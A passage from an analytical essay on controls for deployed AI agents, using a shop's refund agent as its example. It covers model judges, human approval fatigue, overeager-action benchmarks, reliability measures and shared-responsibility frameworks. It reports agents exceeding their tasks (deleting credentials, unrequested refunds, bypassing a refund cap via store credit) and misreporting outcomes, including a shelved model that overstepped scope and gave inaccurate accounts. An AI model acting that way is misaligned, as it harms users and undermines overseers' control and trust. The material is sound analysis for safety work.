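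A judge can also have a low miss rate while barely working, so a company that counts only prevented violations may not notice the problem. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to write a structured report on each request, and the platform blocked any request whose report it couldn't parse. The platform blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of them only because the report was unreadable, and it allowed just ten of 80 lawful requests. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, the platform still blocked all 80 forbidden requests and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

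### When a person decides

The traditional way to handle a doubtful action is to ask a person. A person is also a judge, and their miss rate and false-block rate can be measured like a model's.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

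The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that accounting for both problems probably wouldn't reverse it.

Repetition makes people worse at reviewing approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research that found people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

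Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how fatigue could make more oversight less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After *ℓ* reviews, the probability of catching one is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth review. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed fatigue. Nobody has yet fitted the formula to real reviewers.

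Many people avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found 80 cases in which the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever the script contains.

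Letting people write their own rules in advance didn't help in the one controlled study of this approach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually let through about 40% of the seven, and a model reviewer let through about 46%. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They let through about 60%, even though they saw fewer prompts. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. Some may have liked the extra actions, so not every approval was a mistake, but the rules clearly didn't reliably stop the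 agent from overreaching.

How a company combines human approval with a model judge also matters. Anthropic's testers refused 143 dangerous commands, six of which auto mode had allowed. If auto mode had only flagged commands and let the testers decide, the two together would have stopped the 137 that both refused, or 13% of the dangerous commands. If either could have blocked a command alone, they would have stopped 943, or 90%. A person who rarely sees an alarm would presumably take it more seriously than the testers took their prompts, so 13% is probably too low. Still, letting a person overrule a good model judge may let through most of the dangerous commands the model would have blocked.

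People seem to engage more with some questions than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, against 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. The shop could therefore ask employees fewer and better questions. "Approve $80 on order 1042?" is easy to approve without checking, while "The customer reports a broken lamp. This refund is for a kettle" makes the error obvious. Even a card with the right information doesn't always prevent a mistake, as the Keeta customer who confirmed the wrong order shows.

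### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

A judge's threshold should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action is bad, *L* the loss if a bad action goes through, and *c* the cost of stopping a good one. Stopping the action has the lower expected cost when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

In Turan's table, an unnecessary interruption carries a penalty of 1, running an action that needed approval carries 5, and running one that should never run carries 50. With these penalties, the platform should stop an action if there is at least a 17% chance that it needs approval or at least a 2% chance that it should never run.

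Bhatia and Neuman propose setting the threshold mainly by how hard the action is to reverse, because this determines whether a mistake can be remedied. The harder the action is to reverse, the more confident the system should be that it matches what the user wants.

That is a good default for deleting databases and sending bank histories, but it seems too simple as a rule. The shop can't recall a confirmation email, but a slightly wrong one does little harm. A refund that waits in a queue until evening is reversible only if someone spots the error by then, so if nobody checks the queue, the shop should treat the refund as final. Expected loss accounts for both the size of the harm and the chance of catching the error in time, and reversibility is a large factor in it.

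The formula works only if the judge's scores are calibrated in a further sense, meaning that about 10% of the actions it rates 10% likely to be bad are bad. Bhatia and Neuman object that nobody can check this for a user's intent. But the shop can check it fairly well for refunds, because returns, repeated complaints and the accountant's reconciliation eventually reveal many of the mistaken refunds.

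A very low threshold can also block too many safe actions. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, Turan's judge could catch every unsafe one only by blocking nearly all the safe ones too. If a person has to review each blocked action, the false blocks add to the volume of prompts that makes reviewers less careful. Bhatia and Neuman likewise warn that tuning a threshold only to reduce the machine's errors leads people to make errors.

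Qin and colleagues offer a way to avoid asking the user to approve every action. Their guard can allow an action, record it for audit, ask the user, inspect it further, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. A doubtful script can run on a copy of the files without anyone's approval. The shop could hold a doubtful refund until an employee reviews it.

### Whether a judge belongs in the trusted core

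Fatmi wants to keep semantic interpretation out of the gate. Because Faramesh's decisions are deterministic, an auditor can replay any of them and get the same result. If a language model made the decisions, a replay would no longer be guaranteed to match. Jing and colleagues got different decisions from the same models on repeated runs, and Turan saw small differences even with the randomness set to zero. The provider may also replace the model with a new version.

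A judge can still be useful because many actions have no exact rule to check instead. Nobody has written a rule for working out which order a customer means, so without a judge every lamp refund of this kind goes through. Anthropic argues that its classifier is worth having despite its errors, because people otherwise often skip the checks. Trębacz and colleagues say their judge "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect systems like it ever to give deterministic guarantees.

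The two positions are compatible if the judge can only add restrictions. In Qin and colleagues' guard, a risk estimate can make a decision stricter but can never authorise an action that the user's task or the policy doesn't cover. The shop could do the same by having the gate apply the exact limits first and the judge check only the refunds that pass. An error by the judge could then delay a correct refund or let a wrong one through, but it could not raise the $200 limit.

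The platform can also meet most of Fatmi's requirement for replay by recording the judge's verdict and including it in the state on which the gate decides. An auditor who replays the decision will then get the same answer every time, which shows that the gate followed the verdict but not that the verdict was right.

Auto mode gives its judge more power than this, because the classifier replaces a person's permission. If it misses a command it should have blocked, that command runs without anyone's approval. Auto mode is still an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks or click through them. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. That is sensible for people who will read the commands carefully, but Anthropic's own study suggests that few do after fifty prompts.

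## What the agent's own logic must ensure

Permissions, refund caps, snapshots, verifiers and judges stop or reverse wrong actions, but the agent's own logic has to come up with the right one. Suppose the shop uses all of these controls, and its judge blocks `refund(1042, 80)` because order 1042 is a kettle. The customer won't get her $80 until the agent proposes `refund(1041, 80)`.

Developers can test code and sometimes prove it correct, but they can only train and measure a model. It therefore matters how much of each of the agent's duties they can move into code.

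### Understanding the request

The agent must first interpret the request correctly. Suppose a customer writes, "My lamp flickers. Is it supposed to?" An agent that mistakes this for a complaint refunds $80 instead of explaining that the lamp needs a different bulb. The application can offer buttons for "refund", "replacement" and "question", so the model doesn't have to interpret anything when a customer presses the right one. For typed messages, the shop depends on the model. The shop can estimate the model's error rate by having employees label what the customer wanted in a few hundred old messages and comparing their labels with the model's.

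The agent must also pick the right object. The original agent chose the kettle when it should have matched the word "lamp" to order 1041. Code can narrow the choice, for instance to items with an open complaint, but the model still has to choose among them.

Newer models seem to do this much better. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave current and older models 507 simulated business tasks, including shop refunds, with 20 attempts at each task. A program then compared the resulting records with the correct ones, so a refund on the wrong order counted as a failure even if the agent did everything else well. A wrong change to the records was the main fault in 27.8% of failed runs by o3-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, and in 2.0% of failed runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. As a share of all runs, that is about 22% and 0.7%. (Each failed run has only one label,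 so other labels may hide some wrong changes.)

When a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the customer what she means. Suppose a customer has bought two lamps, one for $80 and one for $60, and writes that "the lamp" arrived broken. The agent should ask which lamp she means instead of refunding the more recent one. Only the model can judge whether a message is ambiguous. Code can force a question whenever a customer has several recent orders, but then a customer who bought a lamp and a kettle would also have to say which item she means, even though "the lamp" already made that clear.

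Li and colleagues' simulated customers reveal some facts only when the agent asks, so agents that don't ask tend to fail. An unfinished conversation, such as one without a required confirmation, was the main fault in 24.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed runs and 0.8% of Opus 5's.

### Duties that code can mostly take over

A sound agent checks that the facts still hold before it pays a refund. Suppose an agent looks up order 1041 at 10:00, finds no refund on it, and asks the customer for a photo. Before sending the photo, she phones the shop, and an employee refunds her. The photo arrives at 10:20, and the agent refunds her a second time because it did not check the order again.

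An agent makes a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error when it checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the software layer that carries out agents' actions. One of these papers tested agents on 66 tasks with such errors and reduced the share of flawed runs from 12% to 8% by rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging the check and the action into one tool.

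The shop can do better because it owns the order record. Its developers can give each record a version number that rises with every change and have `refund` pass the version the agent read. If the employee has changed the record since then, the database rejects the call. Developers can test this precondition check like any other code, but it covers only recorded facts. If the customer mentions halfway through that the lamp works after all, the version number doesn't change, and the model has to drop the refund.

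Code can also make retries harmless. If the connection drops before the payment company's answer arrives, an agent that simply calls again issues the refund twice. The application can instead give each refund a unique key and send it with every attempt. The payment company stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without moving any money.

The developers have to decide what the key identifies. A fresh key for every call wouldn't stop a duplicate refund, because the model's second attempt is a new call and would get a new key. A key computed from the arguments would, like Faramesh's fingerprints, miss a second refund for the lamp under the other order number. A key made from the complaint number stops both that refund and an exact repeat, however often the model tries. It would also stop a legitimate second payment, such as the rest of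 a refund that the shop pays in two parts, so an employee would have to release it.

The agent should also prefer a reversible route where one exists. Suppose a customer writes that she may not need her second lamp. The agent should put the order on hold and ask her, because if it cancels the order, the shop may sell the last lamp to somebody else. The developers can limit the harm by having `cancel_order` reserve the item for a day before releasing it, much as Railway delays deletions. They can add similar safeguards for every irreversible step they have thought of, but the model has to notice the others, such as when cancelling would also lose the customer a sale price that she can't get again.

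### Staying within the request

Code that keeps an agent within what the customer asked for is harder to write. Suppose a customer asks for an $80 refund on a lamp. The agent sees that her kettle arrived two days late and also refunds $15 of its price as a gesture of goodwill. The agent has permission to issue refunds, both amounts are within the limits, and the customer is delighted. But it should have refunded only the lamp, because nobody asked for the second refund and a shop that pays hundreds of refunds a week can lose a significant amount of money this way.

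An agent can stay within its task without minimising the number of steps it takes. Siu and colleagues describe a support agent that has to find out why a user can't log in. It may look up the flags on the user's account, because the diagnosis calls for it. But if it decides the password policy is to blame and changes the rules for other users in the organisation, it has started a different task that nobody authorised.

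Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such actions overeager in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They define an overeager action as one that the request doesn't authorise, even implicitly, and that either changes something or reads data from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder that holds login keys.

In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested also deleted the credentials.

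The researchers built 500 harmless tasks, each with traps like this one. They kept a task only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one. They then ran four coding products with six models, about 7,500 runs in all, with the products' permission gates disabled. A program checked the recorded actions against the traps. For the three models that ran in all four products, these are the shares of runs with at least one overeager action:

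| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands is designed to ask before it continues. The same Claude model overstepped about 25 times as often inside Claude Code as inside OpenHands, so the software around the model mattered more here than the choice of model. The caution didn't obviously reduce the amount of work completed. OpenHands finished 74.8% of its tasks, the most of the four, though that figure excludes runs that timed out. The rates in the table are probably somewhat high, because when a person regraded 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were fine, all in one type of scenario.

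The wording of the prompt also mattered. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions, one of which included a paragraph on what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. With Sonnet 4.6, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. On the larger set of tasks, which also varied in four other ways, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A business should still tell its agent what it may not do, but it can't list every unrequested action an agent might take to be helpful.

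A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs. Its software steers each agent towards the scenarios that most often trigger this behaviour, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary work.

Rashidi finds that none of the six access-control papers in the review addresses overeager actions. The gap is probably narrower, because Rashidi's search was not exhaustive and some systems described earlier tie authority to a request. For example, Muruaga's declared tasks would presumably stop the support agent from changing the password policy, but they wouldn't prevent the deletion of `.env.old`, because tidying a folder requires permission to delete files in it. Rashidi proposes replaying the recorded overeager runs through access-control systems to count how many they catch, which would be useful and take little work.

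### Reporting what happened

The agent must accurately report the outcome of its actions. If the gate blocks the lamp refund because the shop has reached its daily limit, the agent should tell the customer that the refund is waiting for an employee, not that her money is on its way. False reports of this kind are common, as Sadon and colleagues' office tasks and the Replit case showed.

Li and colleagues found that in 79.9% of failed runs, averaged over models, the main fault was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. They also found that some agents carried on as if the call had succeeded.

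The platform can use code to tell the customer about recorded events. It logs every call, so it can add a line such as "Refund of $80 on order 1041: not yet paid" to each message. The customer then has the facts even if the model's own text is wrong, though a message that contradicts itself will confuse her. The shop could also ban the model from writing about payments and use templates instead. But the agent still has to explain why a claim failed or what the customer could do next. Those explanations aren't in any log, so whether they are true depends on the model.

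### What a measured success rate is worth

A company has to rely on measurement for the safety properties that depend on the model. The usual measure is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, is the share it completes in all of *k* attempts.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt success rate, at 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰) in all 20 attempts. The tasks must therefore have varied widely in difficulty for Opus 5, which succeeded in only about 36% of its attempts at the tasks it didn't complete every time.

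Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, completed 57.4% of single attempts, not much worse than Opus 5, but it completed only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 attempts. A company could find out which tasks Opus 5 always gets right and give the rest to employees. If it did the same with Kimi-K3, few tasks would be left for the agent.

Earlier tests show a similar gap. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time in a single attempt and 25% of the time in all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Newer models still struggle with harder tasks. In the hardest category of CAR-bench, a benchmark cited in *Skill Roulette* (2026), leading agents succeeded in all three attempts less than half of the time. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts.

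*Skill Roulette* also describes a small study by Yagubyan, with six models and 19 tasks. Agents that called the same tools in the same order from run to run were more often right, but passing the same arguments each time had no significant link with correctness. The shop's agent could look up the orders, refund the kettle and send an email in every run, whether or not the kettle was the right item to refund.

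Twenty successes in a row don't prove that an agent is reliable, since one that fails at a task one time in eight still has a 7% chance of passing all 20 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that its agent fails at most once in a thousand refunds, the shop would need about 3,000 test refunds without a single failure. The tests would also have to resemble real work, but Li and colleagues' simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds.

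Training can improve an agent's success rate. When Li and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with the program's verdicts as the reward, its single-attempt success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. But some tasks can get worse even when the average improves, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same task before and after a change. This is a sensible routine for any team that switches models.

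### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI treated staying within the authorised task as a condition for releasing a model. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how large the problem was.

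Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. In the shop, for example, when the gate blocks the $240 refund for the table, a persistent agent may find an employee who can approve it. It may also get around the block by using the `store_credit` tool, which has no limit.

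OpenAI's models had already become both worse and better at staying within their authorised scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. In a later test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the usual production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. That result didn't carry over to Astra's successor, which OpenAI shelved partly for exceeding its scope, less than a month after calling Astra its most aligned model. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of such tests, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

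The system card calls model alignment "the primary lever" and adds monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which partly explains why OpenAI didn't rely on its customers to contain the model. This makes sense because OpenAI sells one model to many customers and doesn't control their platforms, some of which surely have no effective gate. OpenAI does rely on containment where it runs the platform itself. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the company had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

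### Infrastructure or intelligence

Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the bottleneck for trustworthy data engineering is "*not* intelligence anymore, but infrastructure". Two of the three work for Bauplan, which builds such infrastructure, and the claim covers only data engineering. Within that field, they have a good case on preventing damage, because their branches protect production data however badly an agent behaves. Qu and colleagues' results point the same way, because the same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped far less in one product than in another.

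Preventing damage doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. Li and colleagues ran every model in the same sandbox with the same prompts and tools, and single-attempt success rates still ranged from 4.7% to 66.5%. In Tagliabue and Greco's own demonstration, a failed repair left the production data safe but the pipeline broken, so the agent's intelligence still limited the repair.

So far the two positions are compatible, and a company can invest in both. They conflict over actions that nobody can hold back for an exact check. The shop's agent writes to customers all day, and no verifier can establish that an explanation is honest or that a goodwill refund was unwelcome. If infrastructure is the bottleneck here too, the shop should keep building narrower tools and stricter templates. The agent would then be safe, but it would be close to a web form and couldn't help a customer whose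 lamp flickers. If the bottleneck is the model's conduct, the shop should wait for a better model or have an employee handle these cases until it has one. The same choice applies to the scheduling assistant, since a user who wants it to see why she is busy has to rely on the model's conduct.

The second view seems right for such actions, though the results on overeager actions suggest that many current models are not good enough.

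The positions also conflict over human review. In Tagliabue and colleagues' design, an engineer writes the verifier and confirms the merge, but they also expect swarms of cheap agents to work on the same data. A hundred agents could easily finish more repairs in a night than one engineer can review in a week. Reading every merge would then limit how many repairs go through, but if she approves merges unread, the correctness of the data depends on the verifier and the models. Better infrastructure can reduce her workload wherever someone can specify what a correct result looks like. For everything else, she can safely review less only if the agents make fewer mistakes.

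## Who is responsible for which property

Several parties could have prevented the refund on order 1042. The model provider could have trained a model that matches messages to orders more reliably. The shop's developers could have made the customer click on the damaged item, and the platform could have run a verifier if the developers had written one. Whether any of them is responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

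A party may be responsible for a failure because it could have prevented it, promised to prevent it, was legally required to prevent it, or has to pay or put things right afterwards. A party is often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If the payment company loses a refund, the shop still owes the customer her $80, though nobody at the shop could have prevented the loss. The model provider could perhaps have prevented the mistake with the lamp, but it has probably never promised anyone that its model will pick the right order.

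### What the cloud model leaves out

Cloud companies divided responsibility with their customers long before agents existed. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this division to AWS's agent platform. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and how much that includes depends on the service.

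Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that the division of duties between the cloud company and the customer depends on the type of service, though some duties always stay with the customer. If a customer builds software on a managed platform, the cloud company looks after the operating system and the runtime, and the customer is responsible for its own code, settings, access controls and data. If the customer rents finished software, the cloud company runs the application too, but the customer still decides who may use it and protects its own data.

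This works because each technical layer has an operator, but an agent's decisions don't belong to a layer in the same way. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. The shop's cloud provider can isolate the runtime and protect the credentials, but the shop decides whether an agent may read the support inbox or issue refunds, and the model determines when the agent does so.

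OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example in which every layer works but the result is still wrong. A company's invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing isn't interrupted. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which was never part of the agent's task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. It also states that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome", which is responsibility in the sense of being accountable afterwards.

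### One accountable party per component

*AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is an attempt by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, to extend the cloud model of shared responsibility to AI. It divides a system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. Its main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, though others may do the work or support it.

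CoSAI illustrates this with a planted instruction that gets a support chatbot to reveal customers' personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud company is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage, and the application developer for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach. The parties can then work out which controls failed and who has to repair each one, instead of arguing over whose fault the leak was.

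The division depends on how the shop gets its agent:

| How the shop gets its agent | The shop's part | The supplier's part |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a finished support agent | Sets the business rules and the configuration | Designs the application, its safety systems and its orchestration |
| Builds on a managed agent platform | Defines the agent's workflows and boundaries, selects the tools, sets the rules for escalation | Provides the orchestration engine, the connectors and the means of overriding the agent |
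| Runs an open model on rented machines | Runs nearly everything above the machines, including the guardrails | Provides computing, storage and networking |

The $200 refund limit is a business rule, so the shop is responsible for setting it in all three cases. CoSAI's summary matrix is less clear than these details. For rented machines, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", which its legend defines as opposites.

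CoSAI covers permissions in the most detail. The deployer defines the business rules and monitors the use of tools, the application developer designs the access boundaries, the platform provides a secure gateway, and the maker of the agent framework provides the permission system. CoSAI is less clear about who is responsible for the safety of tool calls as a whole. One passage gives the agent platform's maker primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution and the application developer a supporting role. A later table makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems" and gives the platform's maker the supporting role. The shop's refund gate could count as either a control around tool execution or an application safety system.

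On recovery, CoSAI requires that a person can stop any autonomous agent immediately. Developers build the override, and the deployer writes the policy for using it and trains the staff. For the most autonomous agents, the deployer must also test the off switch every month or after each new deployment to show that it works. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done, and CoSAI doesn't make anyone responsible for rolling back data or compensating for payments. In the PocketOS case, the framework would help settle who should have narrowed the agent's access token, but it would help much less in deciding who should have kept a backup that the token couldn't delete.

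Correctness gets the least attention. Model providers must validate their models' performance, and application developers must test their safety systems, but no component covers whether a permitted refund goes to the right order.

### Who answers when nobody is watching

CoSAI also shifts accountability as agents become more autonomous. It uses six levels, from L0, where the software only provides information, to L5, where people review decisions only afterward. At L0 and L1, the user or deployer is accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, where people approve or supervise the work, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, the developer and the maker of the agent platform share accountability, although this breaks the rule of one accountable party.

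The shop's agent pays refunds by itself and passes exceptions to an employee, so it belongs at L4. The platform's maker would then share accountability for the lamp refund, even though it had no information about which item was broken. If the shop had developed the agent itself, it would also have an odd incentive to stop supervising it, since that would move the agent from L3 to L4 and pass part of the shop's accountability to its supplier. A supplier that advertises its agents as safe to leave alone should perhaps accept that accountability, but one that merely sells the runtime has little reason to.

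The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, instead bases its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) on its existing catalogue of 247 control objectives for AI. The catalogue divides responsibility for these objectives among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Because the Alliance designed the catalogue for AI services in general, it doesn't fully cover agents that work by themselves, keep a memory, delegate to sub-agents and use other companies' tools. Agent 3SRM maps the existing assignments onto a ten-layer architecture for agents and identifies the gaps.

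Its most important addition is the Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The model also defines chains of accountability for sub-agents. If the shop's agent asks a second agent to draft an email, the shop is still accountable for any false statement in it.

The two frameworks therefore assign accountability differently in the lamp example. Under CoSAI's rules for L4, the application developer and the platform's maker share accountability for the agent's behaviour. Under Agent 3SRM, the owner, presumably the shop, is solely accountable. Agent 3SRM's approach is better for the customer, because she can turn to one party without finding out who built what. CoSAI's is more useful to the engineers deciding which control to repair.

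An owner who is accountable for every action is also accountable for a permitted refund on the wrong order and for a failed recovery. In that sense, the Alliance covers the two properties that CoSAI leaves unassigned. But naming an owner doesn't give them a way to prevent failures. If the platform's gate miscounts the day's refunds, the shop can be accountable for the result without having access to the gate's code.

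### What the vendors accept

Vendors' pages are most specific about infrastructure. Anthropic's *Security model* covers customers who run the agent's sandbox on their own computers. Anthropic secures the session and the work queue, and isolates customers from one another. The customer secures the sandbox image, network rules, keys, tool permissions and logs. Anthropic also lists what it can't do, such as detect a compromised sandbox image or isolate tools from one another inside the sandbox.

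When a customer attaches a memory store to an agent as read-only, Anthropic's servers refuse any change to the store, but this protection doesn't extend to the working copy in the sandbox. The agent can alter that copy with a shell command, and later steps in the session may then read the altered version. A customer who needs the local copy to stay unchanged has to take away the agent's shell and any other tool that can write to it.

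Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that badly configured guardrails, overly broad tools or an exposed environment can defeat a well-trained model, but it doesn't say who is responsible for each. Anthropic does accept some responsibility for correctness, because it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Anthropic still calls knowing when to ask one of the harder unsolved problems, and says its defences against planted instructions are "not a guarantee".

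In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS argues that companies should start with deterministic controls outside the agent. It also warns that if employees have to approve every action, liability shifts to people who "have been placed in a position to fail". Because people review repeated prompts poorly, this warning is a good reason not to hold the shop's support clerk responsible for a bad refund just because she clicked "approve".

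Microsoft gives the customer the broadest duty. In a note on its Azure agent service, it makes customers responsible for complying with all laws and safety standards that apply to the agents they create, and urges extra care where actions are irreversible or highly consequential. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes a similar division for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The platform supplies monitoring, policy enforcement and audit records, while the customer configures them, decides what its agents may do, and is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but advises customers not to treat it as settled.

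Each vendor emphasizes the part it sells. AWS, which sells gateways, recommends external controls first, while Anthropic, which sells a model, gives more space to training. The vendors all leave most of the outcome to the customer, which is in their own interest. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility more evenly among model developers, deployers and users, but in very general terms.

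The vendors are right that the shop should answer to its own customers, because the shop chose to use an agent, set its limits and profits from its work. But a vendor may still owe the shop something when the vendor's own component fails. "The customer owns the outcome", where the customer is the shop, can easily suggest both that the shop is responsible to its buyers and that the vendor owes the shop nothing.

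The deployer may also be unsure which person in its organization is accountable for an agent's actions. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes two clear cases from his work as Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. An employee who uses an assistant at her desk is accountable for what it does with her credentials. An agent with its own narrow account, such as one that sorts support tickets, acts under no human's identity. Accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses an employee's identity in systems she isn't watching. The shop can avoid this by giving the refund agent its own account and naming a manager who is accountable for it.

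### What the law requires

None of these documents decides who pays. CoSAI expressly leaves consequences to regulation, contracts and company policy.

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A shop that builds its own refund agent is therefore probably both.

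The heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate and robust. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

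These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, so even then the Act would give the shop few specific duties beyond making clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI.

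The clearest ruling on whether a company can blame its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, and CoSAI reports that the airline had to pay $812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, but it would be strange if a firm's responsibility for its software didn't extend to the software's actions.

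California has a similar statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, or that somebody else shares the fault.

Both rules prevent a firm from shifting blame onto the agent, but they don't settle how the shop and its suppliers should divide the loss. Contracts usually do that, and software suppliers commonly use them to cap what they owe.

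### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The economic analysis of law offers a principle for dividing such losses. Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that an accident's cost should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For agents, the argument would run as follows:

1. For each kind of failure, one party can prevent it at the lowest cost.
2. People can identify that party before the failure happens.
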